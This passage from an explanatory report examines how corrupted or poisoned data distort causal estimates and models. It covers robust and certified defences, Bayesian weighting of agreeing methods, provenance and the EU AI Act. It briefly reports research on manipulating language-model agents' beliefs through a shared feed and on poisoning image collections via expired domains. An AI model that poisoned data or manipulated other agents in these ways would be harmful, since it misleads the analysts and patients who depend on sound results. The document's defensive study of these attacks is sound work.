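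### Making the estimate less sensitive

Analysts can also choose methods that limit the damage from the start. Some, such as capping the weights in AIPW, reduce the effect of bad records, and others come with a proof that corruption up to a stated amount cannot change the answer. The table lists four more methods.

| Method | What it limits | Budget and cost | Does it cover a causal estimate? |
|---|---|---|---|
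| Outlier-resistant estimation | The effect of extreme outcomes | Little extra computing, but possible bias | Yes |
| Voting across partitions | Changes to a prediction | Depends on the margin of the vote; one model per partition | No, but an analyst could adapt it |
| Abstract Gradient Training | The range of models that training could produce | Any stated budget, but the limits may be too loose to use | No |
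| Exact certification | The worst possible test error or training loss | Up to five changed labels in one test with 100 rows | No |

#### Outlier-resistant estimation

*Outlier-Resistant Estimators for Average Treatment Effect in Causal Inference* proposes estimators that give very little weight to outlying outcomes. A simpler technique, from Huber's work, replaces the average of the five matched pairs with the value at which the signed distances to the five differences sum to zero, with each distance capped at 2 in either direction. That value is −0.67. If a typing error turned pair A's 10 into 1,000, the ordinary average would jump from 1 to 199, but the resistant estimate would stay at −0.67. The drawback is that the cap also limits the influence of pair A's 10 if that value is correct.

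However, if the 10 is correct, the average effect in these pairs is +1 and the resistant estimate has the wrong sign. This matters for programmes such as business loans, where a few owners may gain or lose far more than everyone else. It is debatable whether a policymaker should care about the average then. Broderick and colleagues argue that if average profit rose because one person became wealthy while everyone else was left destitute, one could consider the programme a failure.

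As with medians, resistance to outliers doesn't help when the outcome is survival or death.

#### Voting across partitions

Another approach divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each, and takes a vote. Suppose there are 51 models, and 40 predict that a patient will survive. A false record affects only the part that contains it, so it can change at most one vote. The majority would still predict survival after 14 false records, but 15 could change the result. The rule that assigns a record to a part must not depend on the other records. Otherwise, adding one record could move many others to different parts. Each model also learns from only about 2% of the data, so the predictions may be less accurate.

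An analyst could adapt partitioning to causal estimates by calculating the effect separately in each part and taking the median, but this wouldn't always help. If the trial's 10,000 people were split into 51 parts, each estimate would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Ten false records could affect ten of the estimates and, in the worst case, move the median by about 3.6 points. In the undivided trial, altering ten outcomes moves the difference by only 0.2 points. Partitioning is more promising when a single record can change an estimate greatly, as when a patient has a very large inverse-propensity weight.

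#### Certified training

Certified training is an attempt to prove how much damage corruption could do to a particular model. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method by the same researchers, Abstract Gradient Training. After each training step, the method calculates a range that is certain to include every set of parameters an attacker could produce within the budget. If a prediction is the same throughout the final range, no permitted attack can change it.

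Each range includes some parameters that no attack could produce, and this excess can build up over many steps. The limits are always valid, but they can become too wide to be useful. Existing methods of this kind could guarantee no more than 0% test accuracy in any setting that Sosnin and colleagues tried for their new paper. They attribute this to the datasets being smaller than those in earlier work.

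Their new method calculates the worst case exactly. It combines the attacker's choices, every step of training and the final test in one optimisation problem. For each record, a variable s is 1 if the attacker changes the record and 0 otherwise, and the sum of these variables cannot exceed the budget. A solver finds increasingly harmful attacks and also proves increasingly tight limits on the harm that any attack could do. When the harm from the worst attack found equals the proven limit, no worse attack is possible.

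This guarantee takes a great deal of computing. All the experiments used a model with a single linear layer, and the largest training set had 320 records. With 100 training records and an hour for each problem, the solver could prove that it had found the worst attack only when the attacker changed at most five labels. When the attacker could change more, the solver still gave a valid limit, but not an exact one. The guarantee also holds only for one particular random starting point and a fixed order of the training records, so it doesn't cover a training run that starts differently.

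These certificates concern test errors or the model's loss during training. A limit on test errors would not protect an estimated treatment effect, because predicted risks can shift without changing the number of errors. In principle, the optimisation could instead target the average difference between predicted outcomes with and without treatment, which would be fairly simple for a linear model. AIPW would be harder to certify because it also divides by propensities, which come from a second model trained on the same corrupted records.

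## How much a model's confirmation should count

An analyst may run every check described so far and still not know whether the records are sound, but someone has to decide how much to believe the result. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, can account for the chance that the records are corrupted.

### What a chance of corruption does to one result

Suppose researchers test many causal claims, such as the claim that a certain drug lowers mortality. With accurate data, their analysis confirms 90% of the true claims and 5% of the false ones. With probability c, the data are corrupted in a way that always produces a confirmation, whether or not the claim is true. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a confirmation is when the claim is true than when it is false:

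likelihood ratio = (0.9(1 − c) + c) / (0.05(1 − c) + c)

Multiplying the odds before the analysis by this ratio gives the odds after it. A claim with a 10% chance of being true has odds of 1 to 9. If corruption is impossible, the ratio is 18, so a confirmation raises the odds to 18 to 9, which is a probability of 67%.

| Chance of corruption (c) | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a confirmation, starting from 10% |
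|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 67% |
| 1% | 15.1 | 63% |
| 5% | 9.3 | 51% |
| 20% | 3.8 | 30% |

A 5% chance of corruption nearly halves the ratio because the model rarely confirms false claims otherwise. With accurate data, it confirms 5% of them. The chance of corruption raises that to 9.75%, and about half of those confirmations then come from corrupted data.

A stricter significance test helps much less when the data may be corrupted. If the analysis confirmed only 0.5% of false claims instead of 5%, and still confirmed 90% of true ones, the ratio without corruption would rise from 18 to 180. With c at 5%, it would rise only from 9.3 to 16.5, and even a perfect analysis could not raise it above 1/c, or 20. A tiny p-value from a huge file is therefore only slightly stronger evidence than a moderate one, unless the analyst has reason to think corruption is very unlikely.

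Here c is the chance that a dataset contains enough bad records to determine the answer, not the share of its records that are bad. Nobody has measured this chance for causal studies in general. Carlisle found false data in 44% of the trial spreadsheets he examined, but that figure is not an estimate of c, partly because some of the false data would not have changed the conclusion.

The formula also assumes that corrupted data always confirm the claim, which is the worst case for someone who wants to trust a confirmation. If corrupted data confirmed claims only half the time, the ratio at c = 5% would be 12.1, and if they did so no more often than chance, it would be 17.2. Corruption that always hid effects would leave the ratio at 18, though a failure to confirm would then be weaker evidence against the claim. Finally, the formula assumes that corruption is equally common in studies of true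 and false claims. Forgers have more reason to act when honest data would not give the result they want, but this alone changes the ratio little. If 5% of the studies of false claims were corrupted and none of the studies of true ones, the ratio would be 9.2.

### Why five models can be worth less than two

Analysts often report that several methods agree. Suppose k methods use the same file and their errors on accurate data are independent, which is generous, since similar methods tend to make the same mistakes. All k then agree with probability 0.9ᵏ when the claim is true and 0.05ᵏ when it is false, but corruption still affects all of them at once:

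likelihood ratio = (0.9ᵏ(1 − c) + c) / (0.05ᵏ(1 − c) + c)

| Evidence in favour of the claim | Ratio without corruption | Ratio at c = 5% | Belief at c = 5%, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One method | 18 | 9.3 | 51% |
| Two methods, same data | 324 | 15.6 | 63% |
| Five methods, same data | 1.9 million | 12.2 | 58% |
| Ten methods, same data | 3.6 trillion | 7.6 | 46% |
| One method on each of two independent datasets | 324 | 86 | 91% |

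The second method helps because it rules out most chance errors. Almost all the remaining risk comes from corruption, which further methods cannot reduce. Adding them even lowers the ratio, because five methods with independent errors would all detect a true effect in accurate data only 59% of the time, while corrupted data make them agree every time. Complete agreement therefore starts to suggest corruption. Starting from the 10% prior, the chance that the file is corrupted is 28% after one method confirms the claim and 47% after five do.

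The errors of real methods overlap, so the decline would be smaller or absent. If all five were always right or wrong together, the ratio would stay at 9.3. However much the errors overlap, agreement on one file can never give a ratio above 1/c.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, worked out the same effect for police line-ups. They drew on an experiment in which 52% of witnesses picked the culprit when he was present, and estimated that about 13% would pick an innocent suspect. They then supposed that one line-up in 100 is biased, for instance because the suspect looks conspicuous, and that 90% of witnesses in a biased line-up choose him whether or not he is guilty. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% after three unanimous witnesses, then falls towards 50% as more witnesses agree. If only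 one line-up in 10,000 is biased, the probability peaks at five witnesses, and ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

Gunn and colleagues connect this with an ancient Jewish rule. In a capital trial before the Sanhedrin, a court of 23 judges, a unanimous vote to convict led to an acquittal. The researchers admit that their curves for this court are unlikely to be exact, partly because judges talk to one another.

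The five-method example behaves similarly. If each method confirms the claim in corrupted data 99% of the time instead of always, four confirmations out of five give a ratio of about 130, while five give about 13. But it would be unwise to treat a dissenting method as a mark of quality, because the 130 figure depends on the methods having independent errors, and an analyst who knew the rule could add a weak method just to get a dissent.

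Another of their examples suggests a better response. Cryptographic software often checks whether a number is prime with a test that wrongly accepts a composite number at most a quarter of the time. After k repetitions, the chance of a wrong acceptance is at most

4⁻ᵏ(1 − p) + p

where p is the chance that a memory error has broken the test itself. This has the same form as the denominator of the likelihood ratio. Repeating the test shrinks 4⁻ᵏ but does nothing to p, and Gunn and colleagues calculate that on an ordinary computer left running for a month, p is more than 2⁸⁰ times the risk that designers usually aim for. The remedy is memory that corrects its own errors. For the hospital's analyst, the equivalent is to compare records with the ward's notes instead of fitting a sixth model.

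#### Groups of AI agents

The same problem arises when several AI agents examine a question and take a vote. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents reading a shared feed accepted a rumour more than half the time, even under majority voting and when a judge with access to the original material reviewed the answers. Different explanations for the conclusion could all rest on the same unverified connection. The paper suggests recording which evidence supports each conclusion and which connections an agent added, so that later agents can tell repetition from independent support.

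*AI Data Security* (2025), from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in Britain, Australia and New Zealand, recommends combining several distinct models, because poisoned inputs may affect only some of them. This offers little protection if all the models learned from the same data, such as one hospital network's file. For text and images from the web, the agencies suggest trusting an item only if it appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to corrupt many of them. But websites copy one another, so a false claim on 50 sites may have a single origin.

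### What scientific safeguards change

The denominator of the likelihood ratio has two parts: false claims that accurate data support by mistake, and false claims that corruption supports. Some scientific safeguards reduce the first part and others reduce the second. The figures in the table are invented but plausible, and c is 5% unless the safeguard lowers it.

| Safeguard | Problem or improvement | Ratio before | Ratio after | What can still get through |
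|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preregistered analysis | An analyst would otherwise try five unrelated outcomes and report any that worked | 3.8 | 9.3 | Invented records that fit the registered plan |
| Randomised test | Hidden confounding would otherwise support 30% of false claims | 2.7 | 9.3 | Records that someone changes after the treatment begins |
| Access to the data | Outside readers catch 60% of corrupted files | 9.3 | 13 | Faults that leave no trace in the file |
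| Independent replication | A second team collects its own data and also confirms the claim | 9.3 | 86 | A fault that both datasets share |

To preregister an analysis, researchers publish their outcome and method before they see the data. This prevents them from trying different analyses until one gives the result they want, but a contractor can still invent patients and follow the registered plan. Preregistration may also help an attacker by revealing which estimator to target. An audit of how vulnerable the result is to corrupted data needs to be preregistered too. Kim recommends that analysts fix the audit's settings before they see which records would do the most damage, since otherwise they could choose settings that make their result look safe.

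Randomisation removes confounding on average, and a new trial also produces new records. But randomisation gives only limited protection against bad records, since the edited trial with 10,000 participants was properly randomised too. Hiding the treatment from the staff who record outcomes adds some protection, because their mistakes should then affect both groups about equally. Someone with the list of who received which treatment could still edit the records to change the result.

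Access to data helps only if somebody inspects it. In the table, inspection lowers c from 5% to about 2% among the files that pass. Inspection helped with the civil-war forecasts, where outsiders found the fault in shared code and data. But they also needed the original dataset for comparison, which an outsider studying hospital records may not have.

Replication has the largest effect because the ratios multiply (9.3 × 9.3). Under the same assumptions, a confirmation raises belief from 10% to 51%, and a failed replication then lowers it back to 10%.

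The ratio of 86 assumes that the two datasets are corrupted independently. If there is a 1% chance that one fault corrupts both, perhaps because the hospitals use the same export software, the ratio falls to 46, even if each dataset's total chance of corruption is still 5%. If every fault is shared, it falls to 15.6, which is no better than running two methods on one file. A team planning a replication should therefore change the source of the records, the software and the people who enter the data, even if it keeps the same statistical method. Published replications are weaker evidence if teams that found no effect did not publish.

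### Letting the cost of error set the standard

A 51% belief may justify one decision and not another. Acting makes sense when the expected loss from ignoring a true claim exceeds the expected harm from acting on a false one. In terms of the likelihood ratio, the evidence is strong enough when

likelihood ratio > (harm from acting on a false claim / loss from ignoring a true one) × odds against the claim

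For a claim that starts at 10%, the odds against it are 9.

| Harm from acting on a false claim, relative to the loss from ignoring a true one | Ratio needed | Evidence that would be enough |
|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 1.8 | One dataset, even if c is 20% |
| Equal | 9 | One dataset with c at 5%, but only just |
| Five times | 45 | Two independent datasets with c at 5% |
| Twenty times | 180 | Three independent datasets with c at 5% |

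The last row assumes that the three datasets share no fault. If there is a 1% chance of a shared fault, the ratio cannot exceed 100 however many datasets are used, and the decision-maker would have to deal with that fault before collecting more data.

Reversible actions belong near the top of the table. Pausing recruitment to a trial for a few days while someone checks a worrying report, as WHO did in 2020, does much less harm than withdrawing a useful drug for years. A hospital can make a new treatment rule easier to reverse by introducing it on a few wards and recording the results separately.

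#### Choosing a policy from old records

The consequences of error are especially important when the model's output is a recommendation. Lobo and colleagues, who carried out attacks on estimates of how well a new treatment rule would work, point out that such a rule goes into use only if its estimated value is high enough. An attacker could therefore benefit from getting a bad rule approved or a good one rejected.

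The attacker is assumed to know the data, the rule under evaluation and the estimation method. The attacker can alter only a limited share of the records, and each only slightly, so that no single record looks anomalous. The attack picks the records with the greatest influence on the estimated value and moves each one as far as allowed in the harmful direction. Influence only approximates a record's effect, so the worst possible attack would do at least as much damage as this one.

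Besides the large error in the HIV simulation, altering 3 to 5% of the recorded states produced an error of more than 100% in Mountain Car, a standard exercise about driving a car up a hill. Random changes to the records had little effect. But in some tests, including those with simulated cancer and HIV patients, an attacker who picked records at random and changed them in the harmful direction did almost as much damage as one who picked the most influential records.

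None of the five methods withstood attack in every domain. When the attacker could move each record by up to half the typical distance between two records, the doubly robust estimate for HIV was off by roughly 140% to 890%, while two methods that normalise their weights were off by less than 1%. In Mountain Car, the doubly robust estimate hardly changed, but one of the two methods that had done well on HIV was off by 100%. Lobo and colleagues designed a separate attack for each method, so these results don't show whether a single corrupted file would cause large errors in all five.

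A safety margin, such as requiring a new rule to look 50% better than current practice, would protect a hospital against small errors but not against errors of several hundred per cent. These experiments used simulated patients and simple linear models, so they show that such errors are possible, not how often they occur in real records. For a rule that could kill people if it is wrong, a small trial with separately collected outcomes is a much better basis for approval than a higher threshold applied to the same records.

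### What provenance and signatures establish

Provenance is the record of where data came from and what people did to it. Digital signatures, cryptographic hashes and append-only ledgers help protect this record. A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file, and practically any change to the file changes the code. An append-only ledger keeps every earlier version, so nobody can quietly overwrite an entry. The NSA recommends all three and advises whoever revises a dataset to sign the revision.

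These techniques stop some cheap attacks. Many large image collections are only lists of web addresses, and some of those addresses are on expired domains. Someone who buys the domains can replace the images before the next developer downloads them. The agencies say that buying enough domains for an effective attack often costs about $1,000, and as little as $60 for one collection. If the list includes a hash of each original image, the developer's software can detect and discard any replacements.

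A signature does not make a record true. If the hospital with the faulty export software had signed its file, the signature would have been valid even though the file contained ten false survivors. C2PA (2025), the organisation behind a standard for attaching signed histories to images, recordings and documents, says its credentials show whether provenance information is well formed and free of tampering, but not whether it is "true". It also acknowledges that a history can have gaps, because someone may edit a file without updating its history. A later signature then covers the file only as it stood when it was signed.

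Records that are signed and true can still mislead if others are missing. Consecutive numbering in a ledger would expose a deleted row, but not a death that the ward never entered.

Signatures lower c in the formula by removing one cause of corruption, tampering after the record was made, but they don't remove errors or fraud at the source. Provenance may help more with replication, because it can show whether two datasets that look independent contain records from the same hospital or passed through the same software. It also makes repairs faster, because when a source turns out to be faulty, an analyst with good provenance can find every result that used it.

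### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act is one of the few laws that mention data poisoning by name. Its duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in recruitment, credit scoring, education and medical devices. Article 15, the main provision, requires these systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Their technical safeguards must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks on the training data.

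The Act deals with data quality separately. The European Commission's *Article 10* requires developers to have suitable practices for collecting data and documenting where it came from. Their training, validation and testing data must also be free of errors and complete "to the best extent possible". This duty covers the faulty hospital export, which was not an attack.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) explains that the Act does not require complete resistance to attacks, because nobody can anticipate them all and attackers adapt to each defence. Developers must reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. The wording is stricter for accidental errors, against which a system must be "as resilient as possible", perhaps because developers have more control over them. The Act also requires organisational measures against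 errors but only technical ones against attacks. This gap is odd because comparing records with the original notes is an organisational measure and one of the few checks that can expose a careful forgery.

The Act's wording fits some threats to causal estimates poorly. A contractor who invents patients has permission to supply data and so may not count as an "unauthorised third party", a phrase the Act uses elsewhere but not in its sentence on data poisoning. False rows given to a pretrained network as context are not training data in the usual sense, but they might fall under the Act's separate reference to inputs designed to cause a mistake. The Act regulates AI systems, not research findings, so it would probably not cover a single published estimate of a drug's effect, though it could cover a product that used the estimate to recommend treatment.

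None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. It cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight as the reasons. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

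### The cost of too much suspicion

Distrust also leads to errors. Suppose researchers test 1,000 claims, of which 100 are true, and c is only 1%. Their analyses confirm about 90 of the true claims and 54 of the false ones. A reader who dismisses every result from a single dataset avoids 54 false beliefs but loses 90 true ones. Requiring an independent confirmation works far better, because it keeps about 81 of the true claims and only three of the false ones. But it roughly doubles the cost of the research, and patients who would have benefited from the true findings have to wait.

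Gunn and colleagues note that a casino would soon have no customers if it threw out everyone on a winning streak. Similarly, if a journal rejected papers because their methods agreed, honest authors would stop reporting extra analyses, and readers would lose a useful check on errors that have nothing to do with corruption.

Interested parties can exploit the same doubts. A drug company faced with evidence of harm can always say that the data might be corrupted, and nobody can prove from the file alone that they are not. If the company assumes a 20% chance of corruption in unwelcome studies and 1% in welcome ones, it will be 30% confident in an unwelcome result and 63% confident in an equally strong welcome one. Someone who reads only the company's summaries would conclude that the evidence favours the drug.

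Committing to a value of c before seeing the result makes this harder, and so does using the same value for every study of similar quality. Critics can also say which records they doubt and how the fault could have arisen, as the researchers who questioned the Surgisphere registry did. The objection that "the data may be wrong" applies to every study the hospital network has published. If critics instead point out that one hospital recorded no deaths among its 50 severely ill patients on the drug, a clerk can check that against the ward's notes.
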